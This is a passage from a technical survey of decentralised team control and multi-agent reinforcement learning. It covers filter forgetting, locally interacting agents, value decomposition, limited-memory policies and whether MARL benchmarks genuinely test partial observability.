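A controller there loses little by using only its own past and present readings. Its mean squared error is 0.556, compared with 0.547 if it had every reading in the corridor. Without its own past readings, its error would rise to 0.64.

Sharing helps more when the thermometers are poor and no heat escapes. The table compares the first corridor with one where a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, so no heat is lost.

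| Corridor | Thermometer noise variance | Error with own readings | Error with all readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses heat | 1 | 0.556 | 0.547 |
| Loses no heat | 100 | 5.6 | 3.9 |

When thermometers are noisier, a controller has to average readings over a longer time, and heat travels farther in that time. In the corridor that loses no heat, the gains eventually fall by a factor of about 10 per room when the noise variance is 1, about 2 when it is 100, and 1.25 when it is 10,000. The useful range grows as the fourth root of the noise variance, as the optimal controller's range did with the heating price.

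Juncal Arbelaiz, Bassam Bamieh, Anette Hosoi and Ali Jadbabaie have studied how far to share measurements in such systems. McCurdy and colleagues report that Arbelaiz and colleagues found conditions under which the Kalman filter for heat or waves on a line is completely decentralised. For heat, the condition involves measurement noise that is correlated between places. A high reading next door then suggests both that a room is warm and that its own thermometer is reading too high, and the two effects can cancel. In the corridor, the filter would still need its neighbours' estimates to predict the heat about to arrive.

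### A system that forgets and a belief that does not

All these positive results rely on correlations fading in the belief as well as in the system. David Blackwell conjectured in 1957 that if a system forgets its past, the belief about it does too, and Hiroshi Kunita published a proof in 1971. *Phase Transitions in Nonlinear Filtering* (Rebeschini and van Handel, 2014) explains that both the proof and the conclusion were wrong, and that Blackwell's own paper contained a counterexample.

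In that example, someone tosses a fair coin at every step, with Xₖ = 1 for heads and −1 for tails. An observer learns only Yₖ = XₖXₖ₋₁, which tells whether the last two tosses agree. The tosses are independent, so the system forgets its past completely at each step. But

Xₖ = X₀Y₁Y₂⋯Yₖ,

so an observer who knows the first toss knows every later one, while an observer who does not know it can only guess. The first toss never loses its value.

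Any noise in the reports removes this effect. If each report is wrong with probability p, the advantage of knowing X₀ is multiplied by 1 − 2p at each step. With p = 0.01, it falls below 1 per cent of its original size after 228 steps.

Rebeschini and van Handel extend the example to an infinitely long row of members who each toss a fair coin at every step. One sensor reports whether a member's coin agrees with its previous toss, and another whether it agrees with the right-hand neighbour's coin. Each report is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. They prove that the effect of the initial coins on the belief dies out when p is close enough to ½, but lasts forever when p is small enough, even if it is above zero. Such a sudden change as a parameter varies is called a phase transition.

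A grid of all the tosses, with time in one direction and position in the other, shows why the memory lasts. If the observer knows the initial coins but guesses a later one wrongly, that coin belongs to a patch of wrong guesses. Every correct report comparing a coin just inside the patch with one just outside contradicts the guesses. Such a patch is therefore a plausible explanation of the data only if about half or more of the reports along its boundary are wrong.

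For small p, the probability of this falls exponentially with the length l of the boundary. At most l · 3^(l−1) patches with a boundary of length l contain a given coin, and when p is small enough, the probability falls fast enough to outweigh this number. The bound doesn't depend on how long ago the initial coins were tossed. With a single coin, by contrast, one false report can make the observer get every toss after some moment wrong.

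Suppose, for simplicity, that the row is finite, comparisons between neighbours are never wrong, and comparisons with the previous toss are wrong 10 per cent of the time. The observer then knows the whole row except for whether every coin should be reversed. In a row of 21 coins, most of the comparisons with the previous toss are wrong in only about one step in 740,000. The influence of the starting information therefore fades eventually in a finite row, but the time this takes grows very quickly with the row's length.

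The constants in the proof give permanent memory for p below about 0.00007 and forgetting for p above about 0.494, so they don't locate the transition precisely. Rebeschini and van Handel believe that a single threshold separates the two cases, but they could not prove it.

In this system no coin affects any later coin, so the row-sum condition for the exponential decay property holds with ρ = 0. Even so, the belief depends on information from arbitrarily long ago. The same problem arises in space in a version without time. If an observer sees noisy comparisons of neighbouring black or white pixels in a large picture, knowing the pixels outside a region can help identify one deep inside it, however large the region is.

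The block filter theorem doesn't cover these examples, because it requires each reading to depend on one member's present state. Here the readings compare coins, so they stay the same if every coin is reversed, and the observability constant is zero. Rebeschini and van Handel conjecture that such symmetries are the only obstacle. In the simplest version of their conjecture, each member has a two-valued state and a sensor that reports it correctly with a fixed probability other than ½. They conjecture that in this case, if the system forgets its past, the belief does too.

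They could prove only related results. One covers continuous time, for systems that look the same from every position. Another covers pictures in which a black pixel makes its neighbours more likely to be black. A warm room likewise makes its neighbours more likely to be warm, but the proof for pictures does not extend to systems that change over time. A corridor whose thermometers report "warm" or "cold" would satisfy the conjecture's condition on sensors, but the conjecture would not establish how quickly the initial belief about the corridor stops mattering or how far away useful readings can be.

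### Members that interact only when close

Some teams avoid the difficulty because distant members have no effect on one another for a known length of time. DeWeese and Qu (2024), in *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP*, model robots or vehicles moving through a shared space. Each member's state consists of its position and some internal variables. Members' transitions are independent, and no member moves more than one unit of distance per step.

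The members share a reward made up of individual terms and terms for pairs. A pair's term, such as a collision penalty, is zero if the two members are more than R apart. The pairs that can affect the reward therefore change as the members move, unlike in a network of fixed sensors.

Two members can communicate if they are within a distance V of each other, with V > R. Members can also relay messages, so everyone in a connected group knows all its members' states, and the group can act as one controller. The group does not observe members outside it.

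Two members in different groups are more than V apart. If they move directly towards each other, the distance shrinks by at most 2 per step, so they cannot affect each other's rewards for at least

c = ⌊(V − R)/2⌋

steps. With R = 1 and V = 11, a group has five steps before it can interact with anyone it cannot now see.

DeWeese and Qu describe three policies that use this delay:

- The Amalgam Policy makes each group act optimally as if no other members existed.
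- The Cutoff Policy plans as if members who lose contact will never meet again.
- The First Step Finite Horizon Optimal Policy makes the same assumption, but plans only c steps beyond the current one. It then takes the first action of that plan and plans again.

DeWeese and Qu (2025), in *Thinking Beyond Visibility*, give a bound that covers all three. With discount factor γ and rewards scaled so that the team's reward at any step lies between −1 and 1, the shortfall from a controller that always sees everyone is at most

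βγ^(c−1)/(1 − γ),

where β depends mainly on γ. The shortfall therefore decreases exponentially with the visibility V. The 2024 paper has a matching lower bound, so no policy with limited visibility can do better on every problem, apart from a constant factor.

That constant is large. With γ = 0.9, β is about 92. Since no two policies can differ in value by more than 20, the bound gives no information until V exceeds R by 76. The bound doesn't fall below 1 per cent of the highest possible value until V exceeds R by 176. With γ = 0.5, a margin of 24 is enough.

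Limited visibility can also make planning easier, because a group must stay close together. On a 100 × 100 grid, three members have a trillion joint positions. If they can see two squares in each direction, at most about 200 million of these need to be planned for. The number still grows exponentially with group size, so large groups require approximations.

### When members can see only a short distance

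The guarantee is of little use for robots whose sensors reach only one or two squares. In simulations, the Amalgam and Cutoff policies often leave such robots moving back and forth, which DeWeese and Qu call penalty jittering. In their simplest example, the left end of a row gives a reward of 200 per step and the right end gives 50, but two members in the same square incur a penalty of 500. Member 1 already occupies the left end. Member 2 approaches, detects member 1 and turns towards the right end. After one step, member 2 can no longer detect member 1 and has no memory of it, so it turns back.

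The 2025 paper addresses this with a larger class of policies. The team plans as if its members could see farther than they do, up to a "thinking radius". When acting, each group fills in the positions of members it cannot see, at random or from memory, and follows the plan for that imagined situation. All these policies have the same form of guarantee, even if the imagined positions are wrong, because the unseen members cannot affect the group for c steps.

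One version stores where each member was last seen and predicts where it has gone since. If movements are deterministic and all members start in view, then as the thinking radius and planning horizon grow, its value approaches that of a controller that sees everything. The table shows total discounted rewards in DeWeese and Qu's simulations.

| Problem | Everyone visible | Amalgam | Cutoff | With memory |
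|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for rewards, then meet | 464.44 | 202.00 | 400.00 | 464.44 |
| Take turns to reach a target | 8.85 | 6.74 | −5.38 | 6.74 |
| The same, with shorter sight | 8.85 | −1,087.97 | −1,087.97 | −201.96 |
| Get past a hidden obstacle | 73.50 | 70.93 | 0 | 70.93 |
| The same, with one route blocked | 73.50 | 0 | 0 | 70.59 |
| Two ends of a row | 2,405.00 | 2,000.00 | 2,000.00 | 2,328.05 |

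Memory helped most when the other policies became stuck. It could not prevent the penalties in the third problem, because the members saw each other only once they were already too close. In the last problem, memory made no difference with a thinking radius of 1 or 2, and with a radius of 3 the total was only 2,070.01. The figure in the table is for a radius of 4.

Several assumptions make signalling unnecessary in this model. Each member sees its own state exactly and shares it with its group, so nobody in the group has to infer it from the member's actions. Members move independently, so one member's action cannot affect a distant member until the two come close. A member could still signal by moving into view at a particular moment. But the bound is relative to a controller that sees everything, so no signalling scheme can improve on the policies by more than the bound.

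DeWeese and Qu also extend the result to members that affect one another's movements when they are close, for example by blocking a path, but the constant β then grows with the number of members. This extension is of little use for the corridor, where neighbouring rooms always interact. If visibility extends to the next room or further, the whole corridor becomes one group, and in the model every controller then knows every temperature.

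### Hidden networks with decentralised policies

The filtering results concern a single belief about a system that evolves by known rules. In the original chain, each controller must also account for what the others remember. A perfect memory keeps an exact record of every reading, so it violates the block filter's requirement that every part of the state depend only weakly on the past.

Policies can also create long-range dependence, as in the row of copying members. If each controller can make its room warm or cold and the next thermometer reliably detects which, the team can relay a bit along the whole corridor. A theorem about local beliefs would have to exclude such policies or show that the team does not need them.

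Learning methods can estimate distant states without such a theorem. In *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Pritz and Leung (2025) train a neural network for each member to predict the full state from that member's own history. The members then learn their policies without communicating. The initial training requires data that include the true states, and the method doesn't bound how much a member loses by not having the others' readings.

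No result in this literature shows that, in a general network with noisy local observations, policies using only readings within κ hops come within Cρ^κ of the team optimum, where the constants C and ρ < 1 do not depend on the network's size. A proof would have to bound both how far correlations spread in members' beliefs and the value of signalling. It would not show how to compute the best local policies, which can be hard even when every member sees its own state.

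## What this means for multi-agent reinforcement learning with limited observation

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a team learns its policies by trial and error, often in a simulator. A simulator tracks the full state, so it can provide information during training that the members will lack later. The usual arrangement is centralised training with decentralised execution. As *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) describes it, the learning algorithm has access to all the members' observations and possibly the hidden state, but it must produce policies that can run without that extra information.

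This makes learning easier, but it does not change the information structure under which the team will act. The team can carry out the same policies as before, so its optimum is the same and its members may still gain by signalling. Finding that optimum is no easier, because the proof that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete already assumes a central planner who knows the model exactly. In the corridor, a simulator could record all 20 true temperatures during training, but each heater would still have to act using only its own thermometer.

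Training on hidden information can even be misleading. In Dec-Tiger, the listening problem described earlier, a controller that sees the tiger opens the safe door immediately, so members trained to copy it would never learn to listen.

Many methods therefore use the extra information only in the critic, which estimates how valuable actions are. The policy, or actor, still uses local observations. MAPPO, a popular method, has a central critic, while its simpler relative IPPO gives each team member its own critic. A central critic is not always better. In *TABX* (2026), which introduces a battle simulator, IPPO outperformed MAPPO in three scenarios.

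### Splitting the joint value

Value decomposition avoids comparing every joint action by restricting the form of the joint value. The simplest version, described by Varela, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Distributed Value Decomposition Networks with Networked Agents*, is a sum:

Q(o, a) = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + … + Qₘ(oₘ, aₘ).

If the team's value is approximated by a sum of one term per member, each member can maximise its own term using its own observation. The sum is exact if the members' dynamics, observations and rewards are all separate, but the members then have independent problems and no need to coordinate.

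Some very small games do not fit this form. Suppose two members each choose A or B, and the team earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 if they differ. In any sum Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂), the values of (A, A) and (B, B) have the same total as those of (A, B) and (B, A), because both totals contain the same four terms, but in this game the totals are 3 and 0.

QMIX, another widely used method, replaces the sum with a learned function that cannot decrease when a member's value increases. It can't represent this game either. If member 1 valued A at least as highly as B, then (A, B) would have to be worth at least as much as (B, B), but (A, B) is worth 0 and (B, B) is worth 1. If member 1 preferred B, then (B, A) would have to be worth at least as much as (A, A), which is also false.

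An inaccurate fit can still lead to the right actions, depending on the data. If both members try A and B equally often, the best-fitting sum gives 1.25 to (A, A) and 0.25 to (B, B), so the members correctly choose A. But if each tries A with probability q, a member earns 2q on average from A and 1 − q from B. When q is below 1/3, B has the higher fitted value, so both members choose B and receive a reward of only 1.

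With more actions, even balanced exploration can fail. Suppose two robots earn 10 if both lift a crate, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does, and each has two alternatives to lifting. If they try all three actions equally often, the team's average reward is (10 − 12 − 12)/3 ≈ −4.7 when a given robot lifts and −4 when it takes either alternative. The fitted sum therefore ranks lifting below the alternatives, so both robots leave the crate alone.

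Varela and colleagues showed that value decomposition does not need a central trainer. In the centralised version, each member corrects its own term using the team's total prediction error. In their version, each member estimates that total by averaging its own error with its neighbours' errors and multiplying the result by the number of members. Repeated averaging would make the estimate converge to the exact total, but they used only one round per update. The resulting policies performed about as well as centrally trained ones in ten tasks. Both versions restrict the joint value in the same way.

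### Learning from a neighbourhood

When influence fades with distance and members see their own states, truncated value functions are another way to shrink the critic. Zhang and colleagues studied what a method based on these functions can achieve when the team maximises its long-run average reward.

The game with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 illustrates the first pitfall. If the members choose A with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and its derivative with respect to p is 3q − 1. When both probabilities start below 1/3, gradient steps push them towards zero, and the members end up at (B, B). A central controller that chose the joint action would not get stuck there, because its expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the four joint actions.

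The second pitfall is that the gradient can be zero at a bad policy when a member's policy cannot depend on the full state. Suppose a token is at L, M or R, and the team earns 1 at each step when it is at L or R. Member 1 moves the token but cannot see it. Choosing "left" moves it one place left, or keeps it at L, and choosing "right" does the same in the other direction. If member 1 tosses a fair coin, the token spends a third of its time at each place and the team earns 2/3 per step. The gradient is zero at this policy, even though it is the worst one available. Choosing "left" a quarter of the time earns 10/13 per step, or about 0.77, and always choosing "left" eventually earns 1 at every step.

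Random errors in training would normally push member 1 away from that point, so it is a minor obstacle in practice. However, it shows that a zero gradient does not guarantee even person-by-person optimality. Zhang and colleagues can guarantee only a small gradient for their basic algorithm. With suitably decreasing step sizes, their bound on the squared gradient falls slightly more slowly than T^(−1/4) after T steps, down to a floor that depends on the hop radius and the critic's accuracy. Halving the part above the floor therefore takes more than 16 times as many steps.

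To get a stronger guarantee, Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for randomness to the objective. The bonus is a constant ι times the entropy of each member's action probabilities, averaged over its local states with fixed weights. If ι is large enough, the new objective has a single optimum, and the algorithm converges to it up to errors from sampling, truncation and the approximate critic. The theorem also requires every action's probability to stay above a fixed minimum throughout training.

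In the game with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, ι = 0.75 is enough to remove the trap. At the optimum, each member chooses A with probability 0.91, and the expected reward is 1.66. The theorem's general test is stricter because it compares ι with an upper bound on the curvature of the reward, and in this game it requires ι to exceed 2. With a bonus that large, the members choose A only about 60 per cent of the time and earn about 0.88, which is less than the 1 they would earn in the trap. Gradually lowering ι after the members have escaped the trap would recover the full reward here, but the theorem covers only a constant bonus.

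Zhang and colleagues also simulated maintenance in a network of machines. Each machine is healthy or faulty, chooses whether to carry out maintenance, and stores its last action. Its future health also depends on its neighbours' health and last actions. The networks were rows of 8 to 64 machines and square grids of 9 to 64. Training lasted 3,000 steps, and each result is an average of 12 runs.

The critics summarised each neighbourhood in a fixed number of features. The table shows the reward per machine.

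| Critic | Hop radius | Row | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 features | 1 | 0.676 | not stated |
| 16 features | 3 | 0.392 | about 0.058 |
| 64 features | 1 to 3 | about 0.676 | about 0.676 |
| Full table | best result | 0.369 | about 0.058 |

A larger neighbourhood reduces the truncation error, but it made learning harder when the number of features stayed at 16. The full table did badly because it was far too large for the amount of data. Each machine has eight combinations of health, memory and action, so a radius of 3 in a row covers seven machines and needs 8⁷, or about two million, entries, but there were only 3,000 training steps. A radius of 1 was enough in these networks. The experiment did not compare the rewards with the team optimum.

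**Changing environments.** Liang and colleagues developed a method for networks that behave differently in use than in training. Each member first learns which nearby variables affect it, then trains in several environments. In a new environment, it uses a few trial runs to estimate what has changed and adjusts its policy.

The method was tested on a wireless network, with grids of side 3, 4 and 5, and on traffic control. In the wireless tests, a parameter of the environment was 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 during training and 0.65 in the final test. The method performed best over the first 30 episodes in the new environment. A policy trained on all three environments without an estimate of the parameter improved more slowly, and training from scratch was slowest.

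The theory again guarantees a small gradient. One of the error terms in the guarantee is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training environments, so going from 3 to 12 environments only halves it. Liang and colleagues tested only problems with visible states and small tables. Neither their method nor that of Zhang and colleagues covers the original chain, because its thermometers are noisy.

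### Limited memory

When states are hidden, one option is the fixed-memory method of Sinha and colleagues. If its risk parameter is held fixed, performance never falls from one update to the next, and the algorithm converges. At the limit, no team member can improve performance by changing only its rule for a single time step. In the intrinsic model, this is person-by-person optimality.

The table gives total rewards over 50 steps on three standard problems. The last column gives the better result from the two leading solvers, which use longer histories.

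| Problem | 1 memory state | 2 | 3 | 4 | Leading solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | −80.9 | 54.1 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 81.0 |
| Cooperative box pushing | 1,112.7 | 1,192.5 | 1,200.1 | 1,204.5 | 1,209.8 |
| Mars rovers | 126.4 | 126.3 | 127.2 | not tested | 129.0 |

In Dec-Tiger, members need memory to combine what they hear over several steps. Adding a fourth memory state cannot lower the optimum, so the drop from 71.6 to 69.7 means the search stopped at a worse local optimum. Box pushing and Mars rovers have many more states, but a team whose members have only one memory state, and so no memory, already comes close to the best known result. Sinha and colleagues conclude that a problem's memory requirement is a better guide to its difficulty than its size alone.

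The search also depends heavily on two modifications, a preference for risk and small policy steps. In box pushing, removing the preference for risk reduced the 50-step reward from 1,192 to 435. In Dec-Tiger, the team earned −100 without the small policy steps, which is the reward for listening at every step and never opening a door.

The running time is polynomial in a problem size that includes the number of joint memory states, and a team of 20 members with two memory states each already has about a million of them. The method therefore helps more with long horizons than with large teams.

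### Learned beliefs and messages

A member can also learn to estimate the hidden state. Pritz and Leung trained belief models to do this, using data from random behaviour. In three grid-world tasks, their method generally earned more reward than two methods based on ordinary recurrent networks, which learn only from rewards what to remember. In at least two of the tasks, all members received the same observations, so the main difficulty was the hidden state rather than differences in what members knew.

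The fourth task tests those differences. Ten members start in the middle of a honeycomb with a reward at each of its six corners, and they earn a bonus for reaching the same corner. Two members know which two corners have larger rewards. The other eight can find this out only by watching where those two go. Both the method and the recurrent networks performed poorly.

Pritz and Leung suggest that the belief models failed because they had learned from random movements, which contain no information about the rewards. This shows how beliefs can depend on the team's policies in practice, since movement towards a corner becomes informative only once the informed members head for the larger reward. To use such signals, the members would need to update their belief models as their policies change.

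Team members can also estimate the state by communicating. In Zhaikhan, Khammassi and Sayed (2025), *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments*, each member updates a belief from its own observation and then combines it with its neighbours' beliefs. Earlier work repeated this exchange many times before each learning step, but Zhaikhan and colleagues do it only once. They prove that the team can still perform nearly as well as it would using the same algorithm with a visible state, provided the state changes slowly.

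A slowly changing state gives information time to spread. With one exchange per step, a reading from one end of a 20-room corridor takes 19 steps to reach the other end. Each member's belief also covers the whole state, so if each room is either warm or cold, every member has to store and send about a million probabilities. The members follow a fixed rule for what to send. If they also had to learn when communication is worthwhile, the hardness results of Liu and colleagues would apply.

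### Whether benchmarks test these difficulties

We learn little about decentralised control from high scores on a task that can be solved without using the available information. Ellis and colleagues examined this problem in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of 14 battles in which each team member controls one unit. They trained policies that received only the time step and the member's identity, so each member could do little more than replay a sequence of actions.

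On four maps, these policies did as well under MAPPO as policies with full observation histories. On some others, they did worse but still won often. Training with either MAPPO or QMIX failed to produce a good policy of this kind on only four of the 14 maps. Ellis and colleagues explain that if the starting state and dynamics are deterministic, some fixed sequence of actions is always optimal. In the intrinsic model, the random quantity ω then has only one value, so the members have nothing to learn from their observations.

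Their replacement benchmark, SMACv2, randomises the units and their starting positions. An optional extension guarantees a clear view of an enemy only to the first team member to spot it. That member then has information its teammates need but cannot obtain. Ellis and colleagues call this meaningful partial observability.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, designed a game for four members. Each member sees its two neighbours' previous actions, then chooses an action and guesses what the others will do. The reward depends on how accurate the guesses are. The researchers also trained "blind" members that saw nothing.

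| Members | All four trained together | Two replaced by fixed policies |
|---|---|---|
| With observations and memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| With observations only | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, recurrent network | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, ordinary network | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Blind members did almost as well because they learned a convention, such as always choosing the same action. The convention failed when two members were replaced. When Tessera and colleagues instead trained members from the start alongside partners that followed repeating cycles, members with memory learned to predict those partners, but blind members did not.

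In team theory, the conventions that Tessera and colleagues call brittle are a legitimate solution, because members who agree on constant actions beforehand do not need to observe anything. Working with unfamiliar partners is a different problem. The experiment shows that a game can appear to require reasoning about hidden information when the team's best policy needs none.

In February 2026, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues published a larger audit, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*. They trained IPPO and MAPPO on 37 scenarios, with and without memory, using ten random seeds each. Memory significantly improved performance in only 16 scenarios. In 26, one member's history helped predict a teammate's action even when the teammate's own history was known.

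| Benchmark | Scenarios where memory helped | Scenarios where another member's history was informative |
|---|---|---|
| Particle environments | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| StarCraft-style, older maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| StarCraft-style, newer maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Robot control | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked, original | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Overcooked, second version | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

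The StarCraft results seem to conflict with those of Ellis and colleagues, since memory helped on every older map. Memory may have helped because a recurrent network can count time steps, which a memoryless policy cannot do unless it sees a clock. Team members could then use memory to replay a fixed sequence of actions rather than to work out hidden information. The audit did not separate these two uses.

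Its results also depend on the algorithms. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, so remembering past hints should help. Memory gave no significant benefit, but Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because IPPO and MAPPO did not use it well.

### Good policies without guarantees

Practitioners can reply that worst-case theory is a poor guide to what works. Standard algorithms reach near-perfect win rates on most of the older StarCraft maps, and with four memory states the box-pushing team comes within half a per cent of the best known result. No theorem shows that warehouses or power grids resemble the puzzles in the hardness proofs.

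This is a reasonable argument for trying standard methods first, but a good score does not show how much better the team could do. In the maintenance experiment, a designer who had tried only the full table on grids might have taken its reward of 0.058 for the maximum, although a better critic produced more than ten times that reward.

More informative tests would use problems where the optimum, or a bound on it, is known, such as the corridor. One can compute the corridor's optimal cost when messages travel at least as fast as heat, and that cost is still a lower bound when messages are slower. An experimenter could train the same algorithm in both cases, with 2 to 20 rooms, and measure how far its cost is above the bound. Witsenhausen's problem would provide a second test, because its best known policy has a far lower cost than the best linear one.

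If standard methods stayed close to the bounds in large teams with slow messages, the missing guarantees would matter little in practice. A wide gap would be harder to interpret, because slower messages may also raise the optimal cost. Researchers would then need better policies or tighter lower bounds to tell how much of the gap is due to the algorithm. They should also train blind and memoryless team members to confirm that the task requires the information those members lack. None of the benchmark studies above compares learned policies with a team optimum in this way.

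### Symmetry when distance does not help

In some teams, every member affects every other equally, so there is no neighbourhood to exploit. If the members are also interchangeable, the team may need only one policy for all of them. *Optimal Policies for Convex Symmetric Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Their Mean-Field Limit* (Sanjari and Yüksel, 2019) gives conditions for this, mainly that swapping members leaves the cost unchanged, all members receive information in the same way, and the expected cost is convex in the policies.

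The basic reason is an averaging argument. If an optimal set of policies is reassigned among the members, the cost stays the same by symmetry. Averaging over all possible reassignments gives every member the same policy, and convexity ensures that the cost is no higher than the original.

Consider the earlier example of two heaters in one room, but with N heaters. Each has its own thermometer, yᵢ = x + vᵢ, and the cost is (x + u₁ + … + u_N)² + u₁² + … + u_N². If every controller uses uᵢ = −a yᵢ, the stationarity condition becomes

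2a + (N − 1)a/2 = 1/2, so a = 1/(N + 3).

With N heaters, the expected cost is 3/(N + 3), which is 0.6 for two heaters, as before, and 0.13 for twenty. The designer solves one equation for one number, however many heaters there are.

Sanjari and Yüksel prove that, as the number of members grows, the optimal policies converge to those of a mean-field team, an idealised team with infinitely many members. Its members interact only through averages, which random differences between individuals no longer affect. In this limit, one member's change of policy has no effect on the average cost, so even a very bad set of policies can be person-by-person optimal.

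The convexity condition rules out many practical systems. In Sanjari and Yüksel's setting, members cannot affect one another's dynamics through the average state, although the cost can depend on it. Without convexity, identical policies can be a poor choice even in a symmetric team. Suppose two radio devices each have a packet, and a transmission succeeds only if the other device is silent. If each independently transmits with the same probability p, the probability of a success is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. If they agree that only device 1 transmits, it always succeeds.

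Training one network for all members pools their experience but imposes the same symmetry. This can exclude the best policy unless the network also receives each member's identity or another way to tell them apart.

### Choosing an approach

The conditions below can overlap, and a designer can sometimes create one by adding a message or a sensor.

| Condition | How to check it | Guarantee | Cost as the team grows |
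|---|---|---|---|
| Partially nested LQG team | Compare message delays with the delays before actions affect other members' readings | Linear team optimum | Polynomial, but the equations can be very large |
| Quadratic invariance | Test every indirect route from a reading to a controller | Convex search for the best linear controller | Polynomial for a fixed horizon |
| Finite team with little private information | Count the private histories a member can have | Team optimum | At least exponential in members, and doubly exponential in private readings |
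| Informative joint observations and a suitable sharing pattern | Compute the observability constant and compare the pattern with the known cases | Approximate equilibrium, or team optimum under extra conditions | Usually at least exponential |
| Separate dynamics, shared reward, beliefs that forget | Check that no action affects another member's state or observations, and test how fast beliefs forget | Approximate person-by-person optimum | Not exponential |
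| Visible local states and fading influence | Add up the influences on each member and check that the total is below 1 | Accurate local values, and training to a small gradient | Exponential in the size of the neighbourhood for tables, not in the size of the team |
| Members interact only when close | Bound their speed and the range of interaction | Near the performance of full visibility | Exponential in the size of a group |
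| Small fixed memory | Add memory states until the result stops improving | Person-by-person optimum for each time step | Exponential, because joint states and memories multiply |
| Interchangeable members and convex cost | Swap members, and test convexity in the policies | Identical policies are optimal | One policy for any number of members |
| None of these | Train blind and memoryless members, and compare results with a bound | None | Depends on the algorithm |
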